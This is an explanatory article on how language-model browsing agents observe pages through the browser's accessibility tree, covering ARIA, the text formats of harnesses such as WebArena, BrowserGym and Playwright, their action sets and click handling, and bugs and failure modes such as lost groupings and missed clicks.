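# Web browsing agents that read the accessibility tree: how they observe pages, act, and fail

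## What a browsing agent is and what the accessibility tree is

A browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser. Software called the harness gives the model an instruction and a description of the current page. The model answers with a command, such as a click or typed text, and the harness executes it and describes the resulting page. Many of these agents receive a text version of the accessibility tree instead of a picture of the page. The accessibility tree is an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers, which turn pages into speech or braille for people who cannot see them. It is much older than browsing agents and was not designed for them, which explains some of its usefulness and a fair number of the agents' failures.

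### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the instruction is to order a desk lamp for under $40 from an online shop. The harness opens the shop's home page and sends the model an outline listing a search box, links to departments, and a link to the cart. The model outputs a command to type "desk lamp" into the search box and press Enter. The browser loads a page of results, the harness sends the outline of that page, and the model selects a lamp priced at $34.

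On the lamp's page, the outline has a line like `[1582] Add to Cart`. The number is an element ID, which the harness prints beside an item so that the model can refer to it. To click the button, the model issues the command `click [1582]`. (The button and its number come from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a set of working imitation websites for testing agents.) The model then goes to the cart, completes the checkout form and clicks the button that places the order. Finally, it issues a command that means "finished", and the loop ends.

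One round of observing and acting is a step, and the full record of an attempt is a trajectory. The lamp task takes about seven steps if nothing goes wrong. Harnesses limit the number of steps because a confused model can keep acting indefinitely without making progress. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) allowed 15 steps and counted anything longer as a failure. A model's report that it has finished is weak evidence that it succeeded, so when the instruction is to place an order, Zhou and colleagues check whether the order exists.

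### What the browser holds

The shop's server sends HTML, a text file whose tags mark elements such as headings, links and form fields. The browser turns the file into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. Later changes to the page happen in the DOM and leave the HTML file as it was. For example, when a script changes the cart counter from 0 to 1 in the DOM, the file still contains the 0.

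The server also sends style rules, written in CSS, which set colours, sizes and positions and can hide an element completely. The browser uses the DOM and the styles to work out a layout (a rectangle for each thing it has to draw), then paints the page. A sighted shopper uses only the painted page.

A screen reader can do little with painted pixels. It could read the DOM, but most of a modern DOM is wrapper elements, and New Zealand Government's *Browsers, code and assistive technologies* calls it an inefficient interface for the many kinds of assistive software. Browsers therefore use information from the DOM to create a parallel tree of "accessible objects", according to *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026) says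 an element gets an object if it might produce an event that assistive software needs to know about, or if it has a property or relationship worth reporting. A box that only adds a margin around something doesn't get an object because it meets neither condition.

Chrome, at least, does the pruning in two stages. Bay explains in *Full accessibility tree in Chrome DevTools* that the browser's engine first builds an internal tree that still contains many empty wrappers, marked as ignored. Chrome does not pass these ignored nodes to assistive software. Its developer tools also hide them and attach their children to the next node up, so a button six boxes deep in the DOM can appear just under the root of the displayed tree.

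Styles also affect the tree. Setting an element to `display:none` removes it, but elements that are outside the window, behind another object, or at zero opacity stay in. The tree therefore includes elements that aren't visible on the screen, such as the shop's footer three screens down.

A screen reader also passes the user's actions back to the browser. *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, describes this process for a click. The screen reader speaks the name of a button, and the user signals to press it. The screen reader then relays "click" to the browser through the operating system's accessibility interface, and the browser fires the appropriate events in the page's scripts. A browsing agent works in roughly the same way, with a language model in place of the user, although its clicks usually reach the browser by a different route.

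### Role, name, state and hierarchy

Each node in the tree carries a few facts. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, the role is the kind of thing the node represents, such as a button, link, heading or list, and the accessible name is how we can refer to it. The name is a short string such as "Add to cart". A state is a condition that, unlike the role, can change as people use the page, such as ticked or unticked, expanded or collapsed, disabled, or focused. Some nodes also have a value, such as the number in a quantity field, or a longer description.

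The tree also has a hierarchy of parent and child nodes. An agent can tell from the nesting that five links form one menu, or that a price and a button belong to the same item in a list of lamps. Without the hierarchy, an agent facing twenty identical "Add to cart" buttons could tell them apart only by their order.

Here is a fragment of the lamp page in HTML. The last line is a `<div>`, a generic container in HTML, with a script that runs when it is clicked.

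```html
<h1>Desk lamp</h1>
<div class="row">
  <label for="qty">Quantity</label>
  <input id="qty" type="number" value="1">
</div>
<div class="row">
  <button>Add to cart</button>
  <div class="btn" onclick="save()">Save for later</div>
</div>
```

Simplified, and without the ignored wrappers, the tree comes out something like this:

```
heading "Desk lamp"
text "Quantity"
spinbutton "Quantity", value 1, focusable
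button "Add to cart", focusable
text "Save for later"
```

With suitable styling, the last two items look the same on the screen. In the tree, one is a button and the other is loose text, with no sign that clicking it does anything. The web developer Murg made the same comparison in Firefox in *The Gift You Do NOT Want*. The real button had the role "button", took its name from its text, and was focusable, meaning a person can reach it with the Tab key. The clickable `<div>` had the role "generic" and no name, and was not focusable.

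The missing name looks odd, given that the words are right there inside the box. It follows from how browsers compute names. W3C sets out an order of precedence, and the browser takes the first source that yields any text:

1. other elements that the author has designated as the label, with the attribute `aria-labelledby`
2. a label that the author has written into the attribute `aria-label`
3. HTML's own labelling, such as the `<label>` beside the quantity field or the alternative text of an image
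4. the text inside the element
5. a tooltip

The role determines which of these apply. A button may take its name from its contents, but a generic box is not allowed to have a name, so its text appears in the tree only as text, not as the name of something to press. A button that contains only an icon, with no alternative text or label, has no name.

### What ARIA adds

Two of those sources begin with `aria-`. ARIA, short for Accessible Rich Internet Applications, is a set of HTML attributes that web developers use to state or correct an element's role, name or state. It dates from the years when websites were turning into applications and developers had begun building menus, sliders and tick boxes from scripts and generic elements. Screen readers could not identify these controls or detect whether a box was ticked. W3C (2006) published the first drafts on 26 September 2006 as three documents: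 a roadmap, a list of roles, and a list of states and properties. Version 1.0 became a finished standard in 2014, and version 1.3 was still a working draft in June 2026.

An ARIA role overrides an element's built-in role. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2026) gives the example of a plain text field that a developer has turned into a number picker with up and down arrows. "Text field" no longer fully describes the control, so the developer adds `role="spinbutton"` and the browser reports that role instead. The override changes the accessibility tree but not the DOM.

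It also leaves the element's behaviour unchanged. When Murg repaired the fake button with `role="button"` and `tabindex="0"`, it gained a role, a name and a place in the Tab order, but it did not respond to the Enter key or the space bar until she wrote separate scripts for them. Even then, Firefox listed its action as "Click", where the real button had "Press", and she searched the browsers' source code without finding the reason. The missing keyboard support matters less to an agent that clicks with a simulated mouse than to a person at a keyboard, because the agent mostly needs the role and the name.

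The accessibility tree can also show a working element as disabled. W3C's *ARIA in HTML* (2026) gives the example of a link with `aria-disabled="true"`, which the browser reports as disabled even though it still works when clicked. An agent relying on the tree would skip that link. Partly for such reasons, W3C tells page authors to use a native HTML element wherever one exists and to keep ARIA for the rest. How well they follow this advice directly affects what an agent can do on their pages.

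### Why agent builders took up the tree

The most pressing problem with raw HTML was its length. Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The window has to hold the instruction, the current page and whatever the harness keeps of earlier steps. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform, pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML, too many for early models to accept.

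The accessibility tree is much smaller than the HTML. When Enomoto and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on WorkArena, the average input per step was 6,720 tokens with the tree and 56,653 with HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial agent, gives the example of a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that took over 100 lines of HTML, most of it nested boxes and styling hooks. The tree had only two entries for it, a heading and a text box entry that gave the field's name and marked it as required and focused.

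This reason is weaker than it used to be, because models with million-token context windows can read a page's full HTML. Enomoto and colleagues found in April 2026 that the stronger models they tested mostly did better with HTML than with the tree, while weaker ones usually did worse. The tree's brevity still saves money at every step and helps small models.

The tree's other advantage, which has held up better, is that it lists the elements an agent can act on. According to W3C, the information browsers pass to assistive software includes roles, names, states and the actions a user might take, such as clicking, ticking or dragging. If each node is numbered, the model can choose an element by giving its number. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a classification problem, in which the model picks one item out of *n* and nobody has to work out afterwards which "Add to Cart" its answer refers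 to. In Vardanyan's example, the text box has the reference 39, and the agent fills it in by giving 39 and the text to type.

General-purpose tools have since adopted the same pattern. Playwright MCP, from Microsoft, and Chrome DevTools MCP both let a language model operate a browser through accessibility tree snapshots and element references. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to outside software.)

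### The same loop in formal terms

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process. The name is forbidding and the idea is fairly plain. In the version that Enomoto and colleagues use, there is a state $s_t$ at each step $t$, which comprises everything that bears on what happens next: the DOM, the login session, the contents of the cart, the shop's stock records. The agent never receives the state. It receives an observation, $o_t = \Omega(s_t)$, which for present purposes is the printed tree. It issues an action $a_t$, and the website moves to a new state:

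$$s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = \Omega(s_{t+1})$$

$P$ is the transition function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. At the end, a reward function checks whether the task succeeded, for instance whether the shop now has an order for one lamp.

The agent itself is a policy, a rule for picking actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi\big(a \mid I,\; o_t,\; (o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)$$

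The model chooses its next action based on the instruction $I$, the current page, and the record of earlier pages and actions. It needs the record because each observation shows only part of the site's state. Suppose the shop shows no cart counter, so the lamp's page looks the same before and after the click on "Add to Cart", even though the cart has changed. A model that sees only the current page may well click again and buy two lamps. If the record shows `click [1582]` one step earlier, the model has reason to open the cart instead.

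In this notation, the builder chooses the observation function and the set of permitted actions, but the website determines the state and the transitions. The builder can show the model the same state as an accessibility tree, as HTML or as a screenshot.

Zhou and colleagues assume that transitions are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. This is reasonable for sites that they host themselves and can reset to a fixed starting point. They avoided live websites because those change without warning and use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out. The assumption is less safe on a real shopping site, where another customer can buy the last lamp while the model is still generating its command. The function $P(s_t, a_t)$ does not account for changes that the agent did not cause. The usual fix is to make the next state probabilistic, which allows for such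 changes in the mathematics, but the agent's view of the page may still be out of date by the time it acts.

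## How the browser's tree becomes text for the model

In WebArena, the observation function $\Omega$ is a few hundred lines of Python that request the accessibility tree from Chrome, remove much of it, and print the rest as indented text. Other harnesses follow roughly the same procedure but keep different parts of the tree. These choices matter because a model can't pick out an element that its harness didn't print.

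### Requesting the tree

The harness sends commands to Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that Chrome's developer tools use to inspect and control a page. The command for the accessibility tree is `Accessibility.getFullAXTree`, where AX stands for accessibility. Chrome returns a flat list of nodes. Here is a simplified entry for an "Add to Cart" button in WebArena's shop, with invented numbers in the last three fields:

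```json
{
  "nodeId": "1582",
  "ignored": false,
  "role": {"value": "button"},
  "name": {"value": "Add to Cart"},
  "properties": [{"name": "focusable", "value": {"value": true}}],
  "parentId": "1540",
  "childIds": ["1583"],
  "backendDOMNodeId": 907
}
```

The harness rebuilds the hierarchy from the parent and child numbers. The last field connects the node to its element in the DOM. The entry doesn't give the node's position on the screen, so WebArena's code uses this connection to look up each node's DOM element, then runs a short script in the page to measure the element's rectangle. This takes two extra messages per node. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026), which presents a method for grouping a page's nodes by purpose, reports node counts for five pages from WebArena's tasks, ranging from 176 for a set of driving directions to 4,151 for a discussion thread. Measuring the thread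 would take more than 8,000 messages for a single observation.

### Removing nodes

Next, the code can discard everything outside the viewport, the part of the page visible in the browser window. Zhou and colleagues included this optional step so that the text would fit into models with short context windows. When it is on, the code removes nodes that have no rectangle, have zero width or height, or are less than 60% inside the viewport. The children of a removed node move up to its parent.

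In copies of the code now in circulation, the 60% rule doesn't work as intended. The formula is `overlap_width * overlap_height / width * height`, which Python evaluates from left to right, so it divides by the width and then multiplies by the height. For a button 100 pixels wide and 40 tall, with one row of pixels showing at the bottom of the window, the visible share is 100 / 4,000, or 0.025. The code computes 40 instead, which is above the 0.6 threshold, so it keeps the button. The error is fairly harmless because the model receives only a little more of the page than the window shows, but it means that "viewport only" is an approximate description of what a WebArena agent observes.

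The code then removes any node that has no name and no printable properties if its role is on a list of eleven, which includes `generic`, `img`, `list`, `listitem`, `paragraph` and `navigation`. Images without alternative text therefore disappear, and the markers of a navigation menu, even a correctly built one, disappear unless the developers also gave it a name. The code also drops most nodes that Chrome marks as ignored, though it never checks for the mark. These nodes usually arrive without a name field, and reading the missing field causes an error, which the code handles by skipping the node.

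A last pass removes repeated text. Chrome often lists a button's words twice, as the button's name and as a text node inside it, which wastes tokens. The code deletes a text line if its text occurs anywhere in the three lines above it, including in element IDs. If a stock count of "82" appeared just below `[1582] button 'Add to Cart'`, it would be deleted because 1582 contains 82. Some copies of the code also delete any text with an apostrophe, such as "Men's shoes", because Python prints it in double quotes and the code keeps only text lines in single quotes. These bugs are small, but many WebArena tasks require a number or a short piece of text from a page, and an agent that never received it would appear to have failed to read the page.

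### The product card

The shop shows each product in a card with a picture, a title, a rating, a price and three buttons. Zhou and colleagues print one card, for an outdoor patio product, both as HTML and as lines of the accessibility tree. They trimmed both versions, and the HTML stops before the price.

| HTML | Printed line | What the line leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `<a href="..."><img src="..."></a>` | `[1543] link 'Image'`, then one level deeper `[1547] img 'Image'` | the picture, its file name, the link's address |
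| `<a href="...">Outdoor Patio …</a>` | `[1552] link 'Outdoor Patio..'` | the link's address |
| the `<div>` around the rating | `[1549] LayoutTable ''` | nothing an agent is likely to need |
| `<span>Rating:</span>` | `[1559] StaticText 'Rating:'` | nothing an agent is likely to need |
| `<div><span>82%</span></div>` | `[1557] generic '82%'` | how the shop draws the rating |
| `<a href="…#reviews">12 <span>Reviews</span></a>` | `[1567] link '12 Reviews'` | the address, which ends in `#reviews` |
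| (trimmed) | `[1574] StaticText '$49.99'` | the size, colour and position of the price |
| (trimmed) | `[1582] button 'Add to Cart' focusable: True` | which product it adds |

Each line starts with the element ID in square brackets, followed by the role, then the name in quotation marks. Any properties, such as `focusable: True`, come last. Indentation shows depth in the tree, so the two rating lines and the reviews link are one level inside the `LayoutTable`.

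`LayoutTable` is Chrome's role for a table that only arranges things on the screen. The HTML has an ordinary `<div>` there, so Chrome presumably went by the page's styles. The role isn't on the list of eleven, so the node stays in the text with an empty name, and the rating stays grouped more or less by luck. The generic node named "82%" seems to break the rule that generic boxes have no names. Its name probably comes from a tooltip that Zhou and colleagues cut from the HTML.

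The largest loss is the product card, the `<li>` element that encloses everything about this product in the HTML. The printed tree has no line for it, so the price and "Add to Cart" button appear at the same level as those of every other product. The picture has become the word "Image", which would also describe every other picture in the shop if the developers gave them all the same label.

The `focusable` property appears in the printed example but not in the text that later agents read. WebArena's code skips seven properties: `focusable`, `editable`, `readonly`, `level`, `settable`, `multiline` and `invalid`. The sample prompts that Zhou and colleagues later published show an "Add to Cart" button with no properties, and a search box as `[164] textbox 'Search' focused: True required: False`. Skipping `focusable` removes little information, since nearly every button has it. Skipping `readonly`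 could lead a model to type into a read-only field, and without `level` a page's main heading looks the same as a subheading. The code keeps other states that Chrome reports, such as whether a box is ticked, a menu is open, or a button has a popup.

The format also omits a node's value. If a quantity field contains a 1, the 1 reaches the model only if Chrome also lists it as a separate text node. Above the tree, the harness prints the titles of the open tabs and marks the current one. The prompt also includes the page's address, the instruction and the previous action.

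### Where the numbers come from

WebArena takes the ID 1582 from Chrome, which has already numbered the node, rather than counting elements itself. The IDs in the card therefore have gaps and appear out of order (1552 comes before 1549, and 1559 before 1557), so a model can't use them to infer which of two elements is higher on the page. For each printed ID, the harness stores the matching DOM element and rectangle so it can later turn `click [1582]` into a click at the right place. It rebuilds this lookup table from scratch at every step and does nothing to ensure that an element keeps its number.

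BrowserGym, a research library that offers many web benchmarks through one interface, adds its own identifier, called a `bid`, to every element in the page's DOM. The same identifier appears in the accessibility tree (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024, *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*). Kwon and Lee use either the `bid` or Chrome's `backendDOMNodeId`, and describe both as stable while scripts change other parts of the page. With either one, the model can still be left with a stale ID if a script deletes a button and builds an identical new one.

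Stable IDs are useful because agents tend to stay on a page for several steps. Kwon and Lee checked this in Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks that people did on 137 real websites. In 78% of 15,394 pairs of consecutive actions, both actions took place on the same page. Of the steps within a page, 52.9% added or removed no DOM elements. If the IDs stay the same, a line in the agent's record such as "clicked 1582" still refers to a button that the model can find in the current text. The harness can also match nodes between two observations and identify what an action changed.

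### What BrowserGym and Playwright print

BrowserGym leaves much more to the agent's builder than WebArena does. According to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, it supplies the DOM and the accessibility tree almost exactly as Chrome returns them. It adds a rectangle and a visibility score between 0 and 1 for every element, so off-screen elements are included and marked as off-screen. The builder then decides what to filter and how to print it. The library includes basic conversion functions, whose output Kwon and Lee give as `[id] role name value`, so in this format the quantity field does show its 1. Two studies can therefore both report using "BrowserGym with the accessibility tree" and give their models different text.

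Playwright, the browser automation library behind Playwright MCP, uses a different layout. The following is roughly how the lamp page would look, following the syntax in Playwright's *Snapshots* and in a set of third-party notes, *Playwright Accessibility Snapshot Format*:

```yaml
- heading "Desk lamp" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- spinbutton "Quantity" [ref=e6]: "1"
- button "Add to cart" [ref=e7] [cursor=pointer]
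- generic [ref=e8] [cursor=pointer]: Save for later
```

The `ref` is the element ID. This format keeps the heading level, which WebArena omits, and marks the focused element as `[active]` and a ticked box as `[checked]`.

The last line, "Save for later", is the fake button from the lamp page, which is only loose text in the browser's own tree. Playwright's format can mark it `[cursor=pointer]`, which means that the mouse pointer turns into a hand over it. This mark comes from the page's styles, not its accessibility markup. It is a good clue that something is clickable, but only if the site's developers set the hand cursor. They often do so for sighted users even when they forget about screen readers.

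Playwright can include such details because it works out roles and names with its own script inside the page instead of taking the tree from Chrome. This also lets it offer the same kind of snapshot in Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari. WebArena and BrowserGym depend on the DevTools Protocol, so they need Chrome or its open-source version, Chromium.

Playwright also has a sparser variant, shown on the *Snapshots* page for its command-line tool. In the page's to-do list example, only the text box, tick boxes and links have refs, whereas Playwright MCP also gives refs to the heading, the list and every list item. The extra refs let a model point to a whole list item, for example to hover over it, but they use more tokens.

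| | WebArena | BrowserGym | Playwright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tree | Chrome | Chrome | its own script in the page |
| Element ID | Chrome's node number | a `bid` added to the page | a ref such as `e5` |
| Same ID at the next step | no guarantee | yes, while the element exists | fresh snapshot after each command |
| States in the text | all but seven that Chrome reports | up to the agent's code | heading level, focus, ticked, hand cursor and others |
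| Off-screen elements | optional | included, with a visibility score | included |

### How groups disappear

A generic node with no name and no properties seems safe to delete, since it has nothing to tell the model. But such a node often holds a group together. Suppose the shop's results page has two lamps, each inside a plain `<div>`. With the generic nodes in place, the tree looks like this:

```
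generic
    link 'Arc desk lamp'
    StaticText '$34'
    button 'Add to Cart'
generic
    link 'Clip-on lamp'
    StaticText '$52'
    button 'Add to Cart'
```

BrowserGym's conversion deletes every generic node that has no properties, and the six remaining lines become siblings:

```
[61] link 'Arc desk lamp'
[64] StaticText '$34'
[66] button 'Add to Cart'
[71] link 'Clip-on lamp'
[74] StaticText '$52'
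[76] button 'Add to Cart'
```

A model can still work out the groups here, because each card starts with a link and ends with a button. Grouping is harder on a less regular page. If the shop put the price above the title, a "$52" between two lamps could belong to either. If one lamp were sold out and had no button, a model might assign the next lamp's button to it.

Kwon and Lee change the rule so that it keeps a generic node with at least two branches below it, provided each branch contains something visible. Both lamp cards pass this test. A wrapper with a single child fails it, so the long chains of nested boxes that make HTML bulky still disappear. In the patio card, the rule would preserve the `<div>` that holds the picture link and the product details.

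They also add the link's address or the image's file path from the DOM when a link or image has no name. A model can infer a good deal about an otherwise blank link from an address such as `/lamps/arc-desk-lamp`. This wouldn't help with the patio card, though, because "Image" counts as a name even though it is useless.

It is less clear how much the grouping helps. Kwon and Lee tested GPT-5.1 on 165 WebArena tasks with the ordinary tree and with the tree divided into labelled regions. The regions raised the success rate from 48.5% to 50.3%, a gain of three tasks. They also came with written descriptions of their purpose, so even this small gain isn't clear evidence for keeping the generic nodes.

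### Frames and shadow DOM

An iframe is a web page embedded in another page. Shops often use one for the card form at checkout, which a payment company supplies from its own address. Chrome's command returns one frame's tree at a time, and the main page's tree if the request doesn't specify a frame. WebArena's code doesn't specify one, so it gets only the main page's tree. Puppeteer, Google's library for controlling Chrome, sends a frame's ID with each request but leaves embedded frames out by default.

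The command-line tool agent-browser lets models operate a browser. According to its documentation, it prints the contents of an iframe beneath the frame's own line and assigns a ref to each element inside, so the agent can fill in a card number without first switching frames. However, it expands only one level of iframes, and it silently skips frames from other sites that block access to their accessibility trees. An agent buying the lamp could then reach a checkout page whose text has no card field and no sign that anything is missing.

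Shadow DOM is less of a problem. It lets developers keep a component's internal elements, such as the parts of a date picker, in a separate subtree that ordinary DOM searches don't enter. The browser builds the accessibility tree from the rendered page, which already includes these subtrees, so a button inside the date picker appears like any other. A harness that reads the DOM directly has to enter each subtree itself.

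### Products that use the tree

Playwright MCP is probably the easiest way for an ordinary user to try this kind of agent. It works with any client that supports MCP, including VS Code, Claude Code and Claude Desktop. It has more than 70 tools. The command-line version saves each snapshot to a file and gives the model a link to it, so a long page uses tokens only if the model opens the file.

In July 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts and secures websites, added an accessibility tree endpoint to Browser Run, its service that lets customers operate browsers on Cloudflare's machines. In *New Browser Run endpoint for accessibility trees*, Cloudflare recommends the endpoint for agents that need a page's structure without the clutter of HTML or the cost of screenshots. When a customer sends a web address, the browser loads the page and, according to Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree* reference, captures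 the tree after the page's scripts have run. For the test site example.com, the endpoint returns nested JSON containing a root node, a heading and a link called "Learn more".

By default, Cloudflare's endpoint returns only the "semantically meaningful" nodes of a page, much as Puppeteer returns only "interesting" ones. The customer can turn this filter off. If the customer requests only part of a page, the filter is off by default but can be turned on. The nodes in the published example have no element IDs, and each request names a page to load. The endpoint therefore suits reading a page better than completing a checkout, which requires a browser session that stays open and a way to refer to the buttons. A separate endpoint returns the tree together with HTML, a screenshot and a Markdown version of the page, for customers who want to compare formats.

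Personal agents use similar snapshots. Clawdbot is an open-source assistant that was later renamed OpenClaw. According to Clawdbot's *docs*, when Playwright is available, its browser tool returns a snapshot with numbered refs by default, or the plain accessibility tree on request. The tool's click and type commands accept only refs. The developers deliberately left out CSS selectors, the patterns programmers normally use to identify page elements.

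## How the agent clicks, types and navigates

The prompt that Zhou and colleagues wrote for WebArena's agents lists twelve commands. The model may reason in words first, but it must end each step with exactly one command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `click [id]` | clicks an element |
| `hover [id]` | moves the mouse over an element |
| `type [id] [content] [press_enter_after]` | types into a field, then presses Enter unless the last value is 0 |
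| `press [key_comb]` | presses a key combination, such as Ctrl+V |
| `scroll [direction]` | scrolls the page up or down |
| `new_tab` | opens an empty tab |
| `tab_focus [tab_index]` | switches to another tab |
| `close_tab` | closes the current tab |
| `goto [url]` | opens an address |
| `go_back` | returns to the previous page |
| `go_forward` | undoes `go_back` |
| `stop [answer]` | ends the attempt and returns an answer |

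When the task is a question, the model gives its answer in `stop`. One worked example in the prompt asks for the price of an HP fax machine. The page's text includes $279.49, so the correct response is `stop [$279.49]`. If the model concludes that a task is impossible, it should respond with `stop [N/A]`.

These commands cover most ordinary browsing, but the model can't right-click, double-click, drag, upload a file or pick an option from a drop-down list in a single command. WebArena's original code also types into a field without clearing what is already there, so typing a 2 into a quantity field that holds a 1 can produce 12. To avoid this, the model has to click the field, press Ctrl+A, press Backspace and then type, which takes four steps. According to Chromium's source code, the typing command for Chrome's built-in agent has a setting to replace the existing text or add to either end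 of it.

### BrowserGym's additions

BrowserGym fills most of the gaps. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues list 32 actions:

| Acts on | Actions |
|---|---|
| an element, by its `bid` | `fill`, `click`, `dblclick`, `hover`, `press`, `focus`, `clear`, `select_option`, `drag_and_drop`, `upload_file` |
| a point on the screen | `mouse_move`, `mouse_down`, `mouse_up`, `mouse_click`, `mouse_dblclick`, `mouse_drag_and_drop`, `mouse_upload_file` |
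| the keyboard | `keyboard_down`, `keyboard_up`, `keyboard_press`, `keyboard_type`, `keyboard_insert_text` |
| tabs and history | `new_tab`, `tab_close`, `tab_focus`, `go_back`, `go_forward`, `goto` |
| anything else | `scroll`, `noop`, `send_msg_to_user`, `report_infeasible` |

`fill` replaces a field's contents, so changing a quantity takes one step. `select_option` chooses from a drop-down list, and `click` can use the right mouse button or hold down a key such as Shift. WebArena's `stop` becomes two actions, one that sends the user a message and one that reports the task as infeasible.

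An agent rarely gets the full set of actions. In a sample prompt for WorkArena, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues offer the model 20 actions, none of which takes coordinates. Actions in the full set overlap. In their example, an agent can upvote a forum post by clicking the upvote button with `click("169")`, focusing it and pressing Enter with `press("169", "Enter")`, or clicking its position with `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)`.

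BrowserGym converts each of these calls into Python code that controls the browser through Playwright. A builder can also let the model write the Python itself, but BrowserGym's *Action space* marks this option as unsafe because the harness runs whatever the model writes.

### From `click [1582]` to the page

To put the lamp in the cart, a WebArena agent ends its response with a fixed phrase followed by the command in triple backticks. The harness extracts the command and matches it against a pattern for each action type. The click pattern requires a number, so `click [1582]` matches but `click [Add to Cart]` doesn't.

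The harness then looks up 1582 in the table it stored when it printed the page. If the number isn't there, the lookup fails. Otherwise, the harness gets the element's rectangle and calculates its centre. For a button 120 pixels wide and 40 tall, with its top left corner at (820, 410), the harness tells the browser to click at (880, 430).

WebArena's original code doesn't scroll to an element before clicking it, or check whether the element is visible, enabled and uncovered. WebArena runs the browser through Playwright, which can do all of those things. But it uses Playwright's raw mouse control, which clicks a point on the screen regardless of what is there.

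If a cookie banner covers a button, the click lands on the banner. If the observation includes the whole page and the button is 2,000 pixels down, the click goes to a point outside the window and has no effect. A link that starts at the end of one line and continues on the next has a rectangle spanning both lines, so a click at its centre may land on unrelated text. In each case, the model gets a fresh observation with no sign that the click missed.

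BrowserGym's `click` goes through Playwright's element commands instead. Playwright's *Supported click scenarios* explains that the library scrolls an off-screen element into the window if it can, and clicks a part of the element that is actually visible. It also runs a set of checks, which Playwright's *Auto-waiting* defines:

- **Visible:** the element has a rectangle of non-zero size, and its style doesn't include `visibility:hidden`. A completely transparent element counts as visible.
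- **Stable:** its rectangle has stayed the same for at least two consecutive animation frames, so it isn't sliding into place.
- **Enabled:** it isn't a disabled button or form field.
- **Receives events:** a click at the chosen point would reach this element and not something on top of it.

Playwright repeats the checks until they all pass or the time limit expires. If they pass, it sends the mouse event, and the harness reads the page again. If time runs out, Playwright returns an error.

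| Before a click | WebArena's original code | Playwright |
|---|---|---|
| finds the element | yes, in its stored table | yes, on the live page |
| scrolls to it | no | yes |
| checks that it is visible | no | yes |
| checks that it has stopped moving | no | yes |
| checks that it is enabled | no | yes |
| checks that nothing covers it | no | yes |

Other Playwright commands have fewer checks. `fill` requires a field to be visible, enabled and editable, but doesn't check whether something else is covering it. An agent can therefore fill in a field behind a cookie banner even though it couldn't click there. Pressing a key, moving the focus and attaching a file have no checks.

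These differences make studies harder to compare. BrowserGym has an unofficial version of WebArena with slightly adapted code. An agent that uses BrowserGym's own actions there gets the scrolling, the checks and the error messages, while an agent in the original harness attempts the same tasks without them.

### Element IDs and screen coordinates

Zhou and colleagues also let an agent select an element by its screen position instead of its ID. If the lamp page has 150 numbered lines, an agent using IDs chooses among 150 valid targets. An agent using positions chooses among the 921,600 points in a 1280 by 720 pixel window, and the "Add to Cart" button covers 4,800 of them, or about 0.5%.

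Using coordinates is easier than those figures suggest, because a model that can see the button isn't guessing at random. Small errors also matter less with coordinates. A model that aims ten pixels to the left still hits the button, whereas one that writes the ID 1528 instead of 1582 selects a different element or none. However, the harness can detect an ID that doesn't exist, but it has no similar test for coordinates because any point in the window is a valid place to click.

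The model chooses an element to click by giving its ID, and the harness works out where that element is on the page. This lets a text-only model use a mouse even though WebArena's printed tree contains no positions. If the shop moves the button, the model can still answer with an ID, and the harness will measure the new position.

An agent that selects elements by ID can only click elements listed in the accessibility tree, and it can't choose where within an element to click. A street map may be a single element, so clicking it by ID always hits the same spot, wherever the shop or station of interest is. A drawing canvas has the same problem. An agent that uses coordinates can click any point it can see.

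Many systems for models that look at screenshots use coordinates to specify where to act. In Amazon's hosted browser, a mouse click takes coordinates and a drag takes a start and an end position, according to AWS's *BrowserAction* reference page. Chrome's built-in agent accepts either an element's ID or a point.

MiniWoB++, an older benchmark made of small artificial web pages, also has both kinds of action. According to Farama Foundation's *Action Space*, it clicks elements with JavaScript, which triggers the element's click event directly instead of moving a mouse. Such a click works even when a banner covers the button, so an agent can pass a test on a page where a person would be stuck.

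### An autocomplete field, step by step

"Click" and "type" describe a plain button or text field completely. They describe less of what happens with a control that a site's developers have built themselves. Suppose the lamp shop's checkout asks for a town and accepts only towns from its own list. In BrowserGym, the relevant lines might be:

```
[210] combobox 'Town' value='', required
[214] button 'Continue'
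```

The model calls `fill('210', 'Wellington')`. Playwright inserts the whole word at once and fires a single input event. The site's script then requests matching towns from the server. Some scripts respond only to individual key presses, so on those sites the agent has to focus the field and use `keyboard_type`.

If the harness reads the page before the server responds, the text shows a field containing "Wellington" and no list. The field looks finished, but the shop still needs the internal code of a particular Wellington, which it stores only when the customer picks a suggestion. To avoid this problem, BrowserGym's sample prompt advises the model to type a few characters and wait for the next step.

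Suppose the model clicks "Continue" anyway. By now the suggestions have opened on top of the button, so Playwright rejects the click. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show the same thing on Google's home page, where an agent tries to click the "Google Search" button behind the autocomplete menu. In the lamp shop, the next observation contains the error and two new lines:

```
[231] option 'Wellington, New Zealand'
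[232] option 'Wellington, Somerset'
```

Developers often attach a pop-up list to the end of the DOM so that other parts of the page don't cut it off. This can put its lines below the footer in the printed tree, far from the field. If the model finds them, it can call `click('231')`. The script then stores the town's code and closes the list, and "Continue" works.

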